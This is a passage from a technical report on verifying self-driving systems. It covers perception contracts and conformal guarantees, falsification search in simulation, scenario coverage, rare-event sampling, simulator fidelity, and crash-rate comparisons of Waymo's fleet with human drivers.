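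With at least 95 per cent probability, the modelled car stays within this set for the full 5 seconds, and the set comes no closer than about 21 centimetres to a wall. In the test, 97.5 per cent of runs stayed within the error bounds. The guarantee holds only if new runs have the same controller, starting area and kind of sensor errors as the calibration runs, and if the equations of motion, which exclude slipping, are correct.

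This guarantee covers a complete loop that includes a neural network, but it is still far from a guarantee for a car on a public road. The calculation took 212 hours for one corner, and the guaranteed probability is too low for everyday driving. Over 20 such corners, if the runs are independent, the probability that the bounds fail at least once is up to 64 per cent. A failed bound may not cause a crash, but the guarantee no longer rules one out.

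### When control changes the data

The induction that resolved the circularity does not work for failure rates. If perception always meets its contract, it does so however the car drives, but a failure rate of 0.1 per cent depends on how often the car is in each situation, which control influences.

For example, suppose an error bound fails in 0.08 per cent of ordinary frames and in 2 per cent of frames with another vehicle less than 10 metres ahead. If 1 per cent of the calibration frames are of the second kind, the bound fails in about 0.1 per cent of frames overall. A new planner then follows other vehicles more closely, which raises the share of these frames to 10 per cent. The bound now fails in about 0.27 per cent of frames, although the detector has not changed. If errors are independent between frames, the share of five-second encounters with at least one failure rises from 4.9 to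 12.7 per cent.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, with a simulated wheeled robot standing in for an aircraft on a taxiway. They collected 5,500 camera images, set aside 15 per cent for calibration, and used most of the images to train a network that estimates which of 15 combinations of position and heading the robot is in. With conformal prediction, the network outputs a set of combinations that contains the true one with a chosen probability. A shield then permits an action only if it is acceptable for every combination in the set.

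The shield changes where the robot goes and therefore which images its camera records. The calibration images may no longer be representative, so the chosen probability may not hold. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shield active, recalibrating and repeating. However, each recalibration also changes the shield, and they leave to future work the question of whether this process can produce the guarantee they want.

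They also found that more confidence can make the robot less useful. Raising the probability from 95 to 99 or 99.5 per cent made the sets larger, so the robot was more likely to have no action that was acceptable for the whole set. Their model predicted that a robot using 95 per cent sets would complete its task more often than a robot whose shield relied on a single estimate. With the higher probabilities, it would complete its task less often because it would get stuck.

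In the racing-car study, Geng and colleagues avoided the problem by recording the calibration runs with the same controller they verified. This is sound, but a new controller requires new calibration runs.

### New weather, a new city and a retrained detector

A contract covers only the environments considered when it was written. Miao and colleagues used simulated adaptive cruise control to test a correction based on perception contracts, varying the roads and weather. The YOLO network detected the vehicle ahead, and LaneNet detected the lane. Rain and fog could increase their errors, and in one scene YOLO missed a vehicle.

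The correction estimates all the true states that could have produced a reported value, and control then acts on the most dangerous of them. For example, if the reported distance is 22 metres and the error is at most 5 per cent of the true distance, the true distance is between 21.0 and 23.2 metres, so control uses 21.0 metres.

Miao and colleagues applied this to 45 scenarios in which the original system had been unsafe. The car stayed safe in 33 of them and took only 2.8 per cent longer on average. They attribute the 12 failures to incomplete conformance, because the set of states learned from data did not always contain the true one. They also rely on experts to choose the relevant environmental factors in advance. The proof for a contract built for rain and fog provides no evidence about snow.

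Moving to a new city changes many factors at once, including road markings, vehicles, clothing, buildings and pedestrian behaviour. Runs from the old and new cities are not exchangeable, so a conformal bound computed in the old city is not guaranteed to hold at its stated frequency in the new one. None of the experiments above involved a real city, so the best available evidence comes from much simpler systems.

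Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* that earlier work on perception contracts had not investigated what happens when visual conditions change. Their method first records how often perception makes each error in each state and turns these frequencies into ranges. A model checker then uses the ranges to calculate a minimum probability of safety. Finally, they use data from a new environment to estimate the probability that the error frequencies there still lie within the ranges.

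In one test, a simulated vehicle had to reach a target in a 12-by-12-unit area. The original model guaranteed a success rate of at least 58 per cent. In the original environment, the vehicle always succeeded, and the estimated probability that the model was valid ranged from 65 to 78 per cent. When Peper and colleagues added an offset of 2.45 units to the position estimates, the success rate fell below the guarantee, to about 50 per cent. The estimated probability that the model was valid fell to zero, so the method correctly showed that the guarantee no longer applied.

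This is encouraging, but the change was large. The test left out smaller offsets because it was unclear whether they counted as a new environment, and a new city might well be equally unclear. The method also needs the true positions of objects in the new environment, so a developer would have to make test drives with more accurate reference sensors, or label recordings by hand, before using the old guarantee. A modest number of drives could reveal a serious problem. For example, if a bound should fail in 5 per cent of runs, 15 or more failures in the first 100 would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

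When engineers retrain a detector, they have to check again that it meets the contract. If it does, the proof of correctness remains valid, and the control team may not have to do anything. This is a major advantage of dividing the argument into two parts.

A new detector can have a lower average error than the old one and still violate the contract. Suppose the average distance error falls from 3 to 1 per cent, but the new detector overestimates the distance to parked trailers by 15 per cent. When a trailer is 18.6 metres away, the detector reports 21.4 metres, and control may accelerate even though the car needs 20.4 metres. This detector would fail a conformance test that includes trailers. Mitra and colleagues describe transferring proofs from one version of a network to the next as an open question.

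### Knowing what to monitor

A contract can therefore fail in new weather, in a new city or after retraining. A car without a contract depends on its perception just as much, but its engineers may not know which errors it can tolerate. The contract in the obstacle example specifies that the car must detect every obstacle within 100 metres and overestimate its distance by no more than 5 per cent. Engineers can monitor these assumptions and restrict the car's operation if either no longer holds.

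A contract that bounds the error in perception's distance estimates is difficult to monitor during a drive because the true distance is unknown. The car can instead monitor the conditions under which the contract applies. If the contract covers only certain light levels and amounts of rain, the car can measure both with sensors and slow down or stop in a safe place before either leaves the permitted range. This works only for conditions that engineers have identified and can measure.

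Another option is to check whether successive reports are consistent. One of the methods in the survey by Mitra and colleagues expresses the assumptions entirely in terms of the network's outputs, so a runtime monitor can check them without the true state. For example, if a car is driving at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and frames are 0.1 seconds apart, the reported distance should fall by about 1 metre from one frame to the next. If it rises by 5 metres, at least one of the reports is wrong.

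Engineers can also check earlier reports against later ones. Distance estimates usually become more accurate as the car approaches an object, so a recording may show that an estimate made 80 metres away was 10 metres too high. This check comes too late to help in that encounter, but across a fleet it can show that the contract is failing more often than it should.

Like the temporal-logic rule about labels, these checks miss an error that is the same in every frame. To find it, the monitor needs information from a different kind of sensor, such as lidar.

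## Searching for failures in simulation

A perception contract covers only the conditions its engineers considered, and a proof about a planner covers only a model of the planner. A simulator can run the actual software, including its neural networks, in situations that nobody has analysed. Falsification automates the choice of which situations to simulate by searching for one in which the system breaks its specification.

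*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) lists four levels at which engineers can describe a test scenario: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car". An abstract scenario expresses this in a formal language, a logical one gives each quantity a range, and a concrete one fixes every value. Falsification usually starts with a logical scenario and searches for dangerous concrete ones.

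### The search as an algorithm

The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Choose a value for each parameter of the scenario.
2. Simulate the drive.
3. Calculate how nearly the car broke the rule.
4. Use the result to choose the next values.

It stops when it finds a violation or runs out of time.

Suppose an automated car is driving at 10 metres per second towards a parked car when a pedestrian steps out from behind it. She has to walk 1 metre to reach the automated car's path, which is 2 metres wide. The automated car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, starting half a second after she comes into view by day or one second after at dusk. The rule requires at least 0.5 metres between the automated car and the pedestrian at all times, so the robustness value (the margin by which the car obeys the rule) is the smallest distance between them minus 0.5 metres. The search can vary her walking speed,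 the light, and how far ahead of the automated car she is when she appears.

| Run | Walking speed | Distance ahead | Light | Closest distance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 m/s | 20 m | Day | 6.7 m | 6.2 |
| 2 | 1.4 m/s | 20 m | Dusk | 1.8 m | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.4 m/s | 16 m | Dusk | 1.2 m | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.4 m/s | 16 m | Dusk | 0 m | −0.5 |

Dusk greatly reduces the margin, so the search keeps that setting. It then tries a shorter distance and a faster pedestrian, which reduces the margin further. When the search returns to the slower walking speed, the car hits the pedestrian at about 19 km/h. The faster pedestrian was safer because she had left the car's path before it arrived. An engineer who assumed that faster pedestrians are always at greater risk would have missed this crash.

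Search algorithms differ in how they choose the next values. Random sampling ignores the earlier results. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the scenarios with the smallest margins, changes them slightly and repeats. This can be much faster than random sampling, but it may keep testing one group of near misses while the crashes are elsewhere. In this example, every crash has a margin of −0.5 whatever the impact speed, so an engineer who wants to find the most severe crashes has to score the speed as well.

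### Perception errors that cause crashes

In the pedestrian example, poor light delayed the brakes. But a real detector's errors depend on the whole image, and there are far too many possible images to search.

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) reduces this problem by dividing the search in two. The paper tests a simulated emergency braking system that approaches a stationary car at up to 40 mph from up to 60 metres away. The system uses radar within 30 metres and a camera with a neural network beyond that.

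The search first simulates the system with an imaginary network that is always right, and then with one that is always wrong. If the car stops in time in both cases, or crashes in both, the network's answer makes no difference. The search therefore needs images only for combinations of speed and distance where the car stops in time with the first network and crashes with the second.

For these combinations, Dreossi and colleagues generated pictures of a car on a desert road. They varied the car's distance, its position across the road and the brightness, and looked for pictures in which the neural network AlexNet missed the car. They then simulated the complete system with these errors. The error led to a collision at 25 mph from 40 metres away, but not at 28 mph from 50 metres. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. At 27 mph from 45 metres away, the system crashed into a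 car in the middle but avoided one at the side.

Another network, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 metres away, but this was harmless because the system did not use the camera at that distance. A detector's average precision would count this error like any other, whereas the combined search shows which errors lead to a crash.

The experiment was much simpler than real driving. The pictures all had similar backgrounds, and the researchers had to define by hand how a position in the picture corresponded to a distance on the road. Dreossi and colleagues say that nobody can expect to prove such a system correct, so they aim only to find failures.

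### Searching for interactions

A robustness value can be a poor guide to failures caused by interactions. Under the school-bus rule, a stationary car always scores 0.2, even if its planner is about to make it drive off. The search therefore cannot use the score to identify which of these scenarios is closest to a failure.

Engineers can help the search by also scoring a signal inside the ADS. Suppose the planner makes way for a bus when the predictor gives it more than a 50 per cent chance of pulling out. The search could vary the traffic, the angle of the bus and the positions of the children, and keep the scenarios that raise this probability. The probability might rise from 10 to 30 to 48 per cent while the car stands still, and at 51 per cent the car would drive past the bus. To choose this signal, an engineer has to suspect that making way matters, but need not know which arrangement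 of traffic triggers the failure.

*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) presents an evolutionary search that scores each test on many objectives at once. On two versions of an industrial self-driving system, the search found more than twice as many feature-interaction failures as searches that aimed only to cover the code or only to cause failures. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues report that experts on the systems confirmed that these were real faults that nobody had found by analysing the features and their requirements. This is good evidence that a search can find interactions that people miss when they list them by hand, although it comes from only one industrial system. The same group's *Automated repair of feature interaction failures in automated driving systems* (2020) addresses how to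 fix such failures.

Interactions can also involve several automated cars. Most searches fix the surrounding traffic and test a single car, so they would miss a failure in which two automated cars wait for each other indefinitely. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a search that puts several automated vehicles in the same scenario. It looks for many different interactions while keeping each scenario as simple as possible, which should make the failures easier to understand.

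### Failures in a real planner

In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the planner in version 7.0 of Apollo, Baidu's driving system. That version was current in December 2021, according to Tang and colleagues. The planner first classifies the situation as one of 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign. Kim and colleagues extracted the 80 possible transitions between scenes from the code, and could test 30 of them in their simulator. They combined these 30 with different movements of one other vehicle, then used an evolutionary search to vary that vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed.

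Apollo failed 520 of 20,635 tests (2.5 per cent). A failure could be a collision, a car that stopped and never moved again, or an unfinished trip or emergency manoeuvre. Kim and colleagues grouped similar failures into 156 distinct cases and traced these to 15 root causes. The number of failures is therefore a poor measure of how many faults the engineers have to fix. It is also a poor measure of danger, because at most 113 of the failures were collisions.

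One root cause was an interaction between rerouting and stop-sign handling. Apollo stops at a sign by placing an imaginary wall in front of the car, and only the stop-sign scene can remove it. The car needed to change lanes but could not, so Apollo calculated a new route and cleared its planning history. Because the front of the car had already crossed the stop line, the planner then classified the scene as ordinary lane following. The wall stayed in place, and the car never moved again.

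In another case, Apollo did not reliably detect a stopped vehicle until the car was about 20 metres from it. The researchers calculated that the car could stop in about 6.5 metres, but the part of the planner that smooths its path for comfort prevented full braking, and the car hit the vehicle. Testing the detector or the brakes alone might not have revealed this failure.

Kim and colleagues fixed four of the 15 root causes, and the failures disappeared without apparent side effects. In runs of nine hours each, their search found ten distinct faults and random testing found four. These counts are small, and the tests included no pedestrians and only one other vehicle, which moved in the same direction as the car.

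Evidence of how well such methods work is often missing. *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz, 2022) reviewed 195 studies and found that many lacked any rigorous measure of effectiveness and that there was very little evidence of use in industry.

### Scenario coverage

A developer also needs to know which situations a search has missed. Code coverage is one measure. Kim and colleagues' tests of Apollo's planner ran 84 per cent of the functions and 63 per cent of the decisions in the parts they targeted. The code that never ran included the "creep" stage for right turns at traffic lights, in which the car should move slowly into the junction. The car's settings always made Apollo skip that stage. But tests can run every line of code and still miss a dangerous combination of distance and speed.

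Scenario coverage instead measures which situations have been tested. In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta divided the area around an automated car into eight cells. They described a scenario by the cells that two other cars occupy at two successive moments, which gives 8⁴, or 4,096, scenarios. They chose 144 of these, partly by leaving out mirror images, and ran each in four kinds of weather and with three starting positions.

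After each run, their software checked whether the planned situation had occurred, because the tested car makes its own decisions. If the tested car brakes early, another car may never reach its intended cell, and the test should not count towards coverage even if nothing went wrong.

Even full coverage of the 4,096 scenarios would apply only to a straight motorway with two other cars, where the automated car can't change lanes. The scenario description includes no pedestrians or junctions.

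When there are too many combinations to test, engineers often cover every pair of values instead. If ten parameters each have ten values, fewer than 200 tests can cover every pair, while testing every combination would take ten billion. The four tests in the next table cover every pair of values in the pedestrian example.

| Walking speed | Distance ahead | Light | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
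| 1.4 m/s | 16 m | Day | 2.7 m |
| 1.4 m/s | 20 m | Dusk | 1.8 m |
| 2.4 m/s | 16 m | Dusk | 1.2 m |
| 2.4 m/s | 20 m | Day | 7.0 m |

The car passes all four tests but hits a pedestrian who walks at 1.4 metres per second and appears 16 metres ahead at dusk. The crash happens only when all three values are combined. The failure behind Waymo's recall also required a combination of three conditions. Testing every combination of three values would find the pedestrian crash but could miss a failure that requires four values, or one at a distance between 16 and 20 metres.

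### Turning a search into a probability

The share of tests that fail in a search is not a crash rate. Apollo's 2.5 per cent, for example, comes from scenarios that the researchers chose because they might be difficult. To estimate how often a car would fail in traffic, engineers have to account for how common each scenario is.

They could simulate scenarios as often as they occur in traffic, but this is slow. If a failure occurs once in a million encounters, they would need about 100 million simulations to estimate its frequency to within about 10 per cent. Rare-event sampling reduces this number. One version, importance sampling, tests dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then gives each result less weight. Let f(x) be the probability of scenario x in traffic and g(x) its probability in the tests. After N tests, the estimated probability of failure is

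(1/N) Σ f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ),

where the sum includes only the tests that failed.

Suppose 5 per cent of encounters with pedestrians happen at dusk, and the pedestrian appears at a dangerously short distance in 1 in 1,000 encounters. Engineers run 1,000 tests, half of them at dusk and, independently, half at the short distance. A test with both conditions has a weight of (0.05/0.5) × (0.001/0.5), or 0.0002. If 150 tests fail, all with both conditions, the estimated probability of failure is 150 × 0.0002/1,000, or 3 in 100,000 encounters. Ordinary sampling would need about six million simulations to be as precise.

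The estimate is accurate only if the traffic data are. The calculation assumes that short distances are no more common at dusk than by day. If they are five times as common at dusk as the engineers assumed, the true probability is five times the estimate. Every dangerous scenario must also have some chance of being tested. If engineers never test in daylight, the estimate leaves out failures in daylight. An ordinary falsification search that simply moves towards smaller margins doesn't ensure this, because nobody knows how likely it was to choose each scenario.

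Another version, called splitting, divides a rare event into several less rare ones. Suppose the car comes within 3 metres of a pedestrian in 1 of 100 simulations. Engineers restart the simulator many times from these moments and find that the car comes within 1 metre in 1 of 50 new runs. They restart again from those closer encounters, and 1 in 20 runs ends in a collision. The estimated probability of a collision is 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 100,000. This works only if the outcome can still vary after each restart, for example because the pedestrian's next step is random.

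### Comparing the simulator with a test track

All these results are about the simulator. To apply them to the road, a developer needs evidence that the simulated car, sensors and people behave enough like real ones.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compares simulated tests with track tests of a real car. The team built a detailed digital copy of part of a test site in California and ran an earlier version of Apollo in it. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian began to cross, hesitated and walked on. The search varied when the pedestrian started, how far she walked before hesitating and how long she paused. The rule required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. About 2 per cent of the 1,294 simulated tests broke this rule, and the failures followed no simple pattern that a few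 hand-picked tests would have revealed.

The researchers then chose seven tests for the track: two that had failed in simulation, three that had passed but were close to failures, and two that had passed comfortably. They ran these 23 times with a Lincoln car and a pedestrian dummy.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Same result on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe | 15 | 14 (93.3%) |

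One of the five unsafe runs was a collision. The simulation was therefore useful for choosing track tests, which are expensive. About eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half-day to run about 25 tests. But with so few runs, the percentages are very uncertain. Even if the runs were independent, the true share of unsafe results that recur could be from about 24 to 91 per cent.

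The details matched less well than the outcomes. In one test, the car stayed 5.9 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.9 metres on the track. In another, the closest distance was 4.8 metres in simulation and ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres on the track. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand. Fremont and colleagues therefore measured the dummy's actual movements in several runs and simulated those runs again. On a measure that combines position and timing, the simulated and real paths still differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at the worst point. Repeated simulations of the same test also differed, but by less. The researchers concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car.

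The same result can also have different causes. In one run of a test that had failed in simulation, Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second and hit her. In another run of the same test, the planner kept switching between yielding and overtaking. Of the six unsafe track runs, the researchers attributed one to perception, one to prediction and four to planning. To find causes with a simulator, a developer therefore has to compare the outputs of each subsystem as well as the outcome.

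### Sensors and other road users

A simulator may be realistic in one respect and not in another. Goyal and colleagues tested cars in simulated rain at night, but in their simulator, CARLA, weather affects only the camera images, not the other sensors or the tyres' grip. A car that passes this test may recognise other vehicles in the rain, but the test does not show that it can stop on a wet road.

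The behaviour of other road users is harder to check. A simulated pedestrian who follows a fixed path may walk into a car that a real person would have avoided, producing a false failure. A simulated driver who always brakes when the automated car cuts in may hide a dangerous lane change. The track tests in California could not check whether simulated road users react realistically, because the dummy followed a programmed path on a moving platform and did not react to the car.

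Engineers can compare simulated people with recordings of real ones, such as by checking how large a gap they accept before crossing or how hard they brake when a car cuts in. But the recordings show reactions to human drivers or to older software. People may react differently to a new planner that drives more hesitantly, and engineers can't record those reactions until the planner is on the road.

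### Generative simulators

The digital copy of the Californian test site required hundreds of gigabytes of measurements. A generative simulator replaces much of this work with a neural network trained on recorded drives to produce the next camera image or lidar scan after each action of the car. In principle, a developer can use it to add a pedestrian to a recorded street or change the weather without building a three-dimensional model. If the images are more realistic, perception errors in the simulator may also be closer to those on the road.

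The network may be least accurate in the rare situations that a falsification search looks for, because it was trained on few examples of them. A generated pedestrian might vanish for a few frames or change size as she passes behind a car, and the search may then report a failure that the simulator caused. A generated pedestrian may also be easier to detect than a real one in a dark coat, which would hide a failure.

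Realistic-looking videos from a developer are therefore weak evidence. A better test is to run the ADS on real and generated sensor data from the same drives and compare its outputs. Geng and colleagues made a similar comparison for their small braking network, using a simulated camera, but they reported an average difference, which can hide a few large ones in emergencies. An independent tester could go further and repeat the California track experiment with a generative simulator, using a site and scenarios absent from its training data. The results of the 2020 experiment cannot replace this test because its simulator worked differently.

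### When a search finds nothing

If engineers draw 3,000 scenarios at random, in proportion to how often they occur in traffic, and the car fails in none of them, they can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such scenarios in the simulator. This calculation does not apply to a search that uses earlier results to choose the next scenario. If such a search finds no failure, it shows only that the algorithm did not find a violation of the rule being tested, in that simulator and within the time allowed.

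A search can also seem finished when it has stopped finding new faults but others remain. In the comparison on Apollo, random testing found four faults and no new ones after three hours, while the guided search found about ten in the same planner.

Widening simulated runs into a proof is rarely possible for a complete ADS with large neural networks, because there is usually no way to bound how much its behaviour changes between the tested scenarios.

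Engineers can still measure how good a search is by planting known faults in the software. They could, for instance, restore a predictor that once made cars drive past school buses and check whether the search finds the problem. Finding nothing in the current software is more reassuring if the search found 18 of 20 planted faults than if it found only two. But this reassurance applies mainly to faults that resemble the planted ones, and interactions nobody has thought of may be quite different.

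## What miles driven can and cannot show

Counting crashes on public roads does not require a realistic simulator. But serious crashes are rare, so a fleet has to drive a very long way before the count is informative.

### Miles without a death

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If deaths happened independently at a rate of r per mile, the probability of this would be e^(−rn). When that probability is 5 per cent or less, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below r. The number of miles needed is therefore

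n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r.

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the US research organisation RAND, made this argument well known. At the US rate it used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

The current rate is almost the same. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 1.10 for 2025, which requires 272 million miles. The rate for the first three months of 2026 was 0.99, which would require 303 million, but in nearly every year since 2014 the first quarter has had the lowest rate of the four. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, based on the National Safety Council's separate count, gives a rate of 1.12, which would require 267 million miles.

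According to Waymo, its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million by the end of June. Between those dates, the fleet covered about 3.9 million miles a week. The table shows how long it would take at that pace to demonstrate a death rate below 1.10 per 100 million miles, depending on how many deaths occur.

| Deaths | Miles needed | Weeks |
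|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million | 70 |
| 1 | 431 million | 111 |
| 2 | 572 million | 147 |
| 3 | 705 million | 181 |

A system with a death rate 80 per cent below the human rate could still fail the test in the first row, because it would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one death in 272 million miles.

Software changes much faster than this. The release behind the school-bus recall was in wide use for about nine weeks. At the 2026 pace, the fleet would drive 35 million miles in that time. Unless miles driven with earlier versions also counted, zero deaths over that distance would show only that the death rate was below 8.5 per 100 million miles, nearly eight times the national rate.

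Comparing a fleet with human drivers takes less time when the comparison includes less severe crashes. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. To show a lower rate, a fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash, which would take less than four weeks.

*How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Thomas, 2016), a mailing-list reply to the RAND calculation, added that the miles count only if the automated cars meet the same range of conditions as the human drivers, and equally often.

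### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

On its *Safety Impact* web page, Waymo compares its crashes up to June 2026 with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. It counts every crash regardless of fault. The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers. The last column below is a rough calculation that allows for chance in Waymo's crash count but not for errors in the benchmark.

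| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The first row is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report confirms it, and marks the severity as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Three more confirmed cases would double the rate but still leave it 90 per cent below the benchmark.

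The reduction also differs by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 predicted. Those 88 made up nearly half of all their injury crashes.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo supplied the mileage, and Teoh and Kidd had previously written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. But the three researchers selected the crashes and built the human benchmark themselves.

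The study found 64 Waymo crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio of the two rates is 0.32 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes, the ratio is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes in about half a million miles.

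The study also allows a better estimate of the miles needed to assess fatal crashes. Human drivers in the same urban areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is twice the national death rate, partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts as two involvements. With this rate as the benchmark, a fleet needs to drive 136 million miles without a fatal crash, rather than 272 million.

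Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles studied, but a fleet with the human rate would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result. In 271 million miles, such a fleet would have about six fatal crashes. We could conclude that Waymo's rate was lower if its cars had been in none or one over that distance, but not if they had been in two. Waymo includes fatal crashes in its serious-injury figure but does not report them separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

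Researchers cannot calculate crash rates per mile for companies other than Waymo. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), operators have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes that met the IIHS standard, but nobody outside the company can convert that count into a rate.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data. A language model classified the written descriptions in operators' crash reports. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a much smaller share of ADS crashes than of human crashes. In the more severe rear-end crashes, ADS vehicles hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind.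 For human-driven vehicles, the two numbers are equal. This agrees with the low rate at which Waymo's cars rear-ended others in the IIHS study. However, the mix of crash types cannot show whether ADS vehicles crash more or less often overall than human-driven vehicles.

### How the human benchmark is built

A benchmark divides the number of human-driven vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles that people drove. Counting crashes instead of vehicles would be a mistake, because a robotaxi's crash with a human driver counts fully against the robotaxi fleet. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An ADS as safe as the average driver would look 74 per cent worse if compared with the crash rate.

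The human miles should also come from similar roads. Both Waymo and IIHS leave out freeways, and Waymo additionally adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. If w_i is the share of its miles in area i and h_i is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is

Σ w_i h_i.

Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in the centre of a city and 2 in the suburbs. If they drive 20 per cent of their miles in the centre, their average is 2.8. If they drove 80 per cent of their miles there, as a robotaxi fleet does, their average would be 5.2, which is the adjusted benchmark for the fleet. If the fleet has 2.6 crashes per million miles, its rate is 50 per cent below the adjusted benchmark but only 7 per cent below the simple average.

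Researchers cannot make this adjustment for speed limit or time of day because there are no suitable mileage figures for either. In the IIHS study, 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Slower roads may have made Waymo's crashes less severe. But 41 per cent of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent for human drivers, and crash rates are generally higher late at night. It is unclear how far these differences cancel out.

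Reporting rules can reverse the result. Until June 2025, operators had to report almost any contact, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. After removing duplicates and incidents that did not qualify, Teoh and colleagues still had 372 reports from Waymo's driverless cars. Counting them all would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, more than 80 per cent above the human rate. The IIHS result therefore depends on the researchers' judgement that 308 of these crashes were too minor to report. Waymo's advantage would disappear if they had misjudged 139 of the 308, which seems unlikely. Among the reports they judged too minor, across all companies, only 16 per cent included a note of police involvement.

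Such judgements depend on descriptions that the operators write. Jang found that 18 per cent of crashes with an airbag deployment looked too minor to report because the description never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided this error by using the separate airbag entry in the federal data. Towing is also a poor measure of severity, because operators collect cars that cannot resume driving by themselves. In 791 of the crashes in Jang's data, only the ADS vehicle was towed, while the other vehicle needed a tow in 159.

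Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32 per cent that nobody reports to the police. The next table compares Waymo's benchmark without this correction to the IIHS benchmark, which is also uncorrected. All figures are injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Waymo's benchmark | Without the correction | IIHS benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
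| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

The benchmarks nearly agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is more than three times as high in San Francisco. This is probably mainly because the IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive. Waymo's choice seems closer to a like-for-like comparison, but it makes a large difference to the result. If we apply the correction to the IIHS benchmark instead, Waymo's current injury rate in San Francisco is 64 per cent lower than the human rate, rather than 90 per cent lower.

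The Waymo was also empty in 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, so fewer people could be hurt. ADS crashes injure someone less often than human crashes do, and Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42 per cent of that gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell about as much as injury crashes. This makes the airbag figure more convincing than the injury figure.

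The benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, as well as old cars. Teoh and colleagues describe this as a comparison with how people actually drive rather than how well they could drive. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re have compared claims over 25.3 million miles with a stricter benchmark. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the overall driving population and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars. There is no equivalent figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

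### Rare hazards inside a good average

A fleet's injury rate per mile is the sum of the injury rates from each kind of situation its cars meet. If a car meets a situation e times per mile, mishandles it with probability p, and injures someone in a fraction h of those failures, the situation adds e × p × h to the total. When e is very small, even a serious defect in handling that situation barely changes the fleet's rate.

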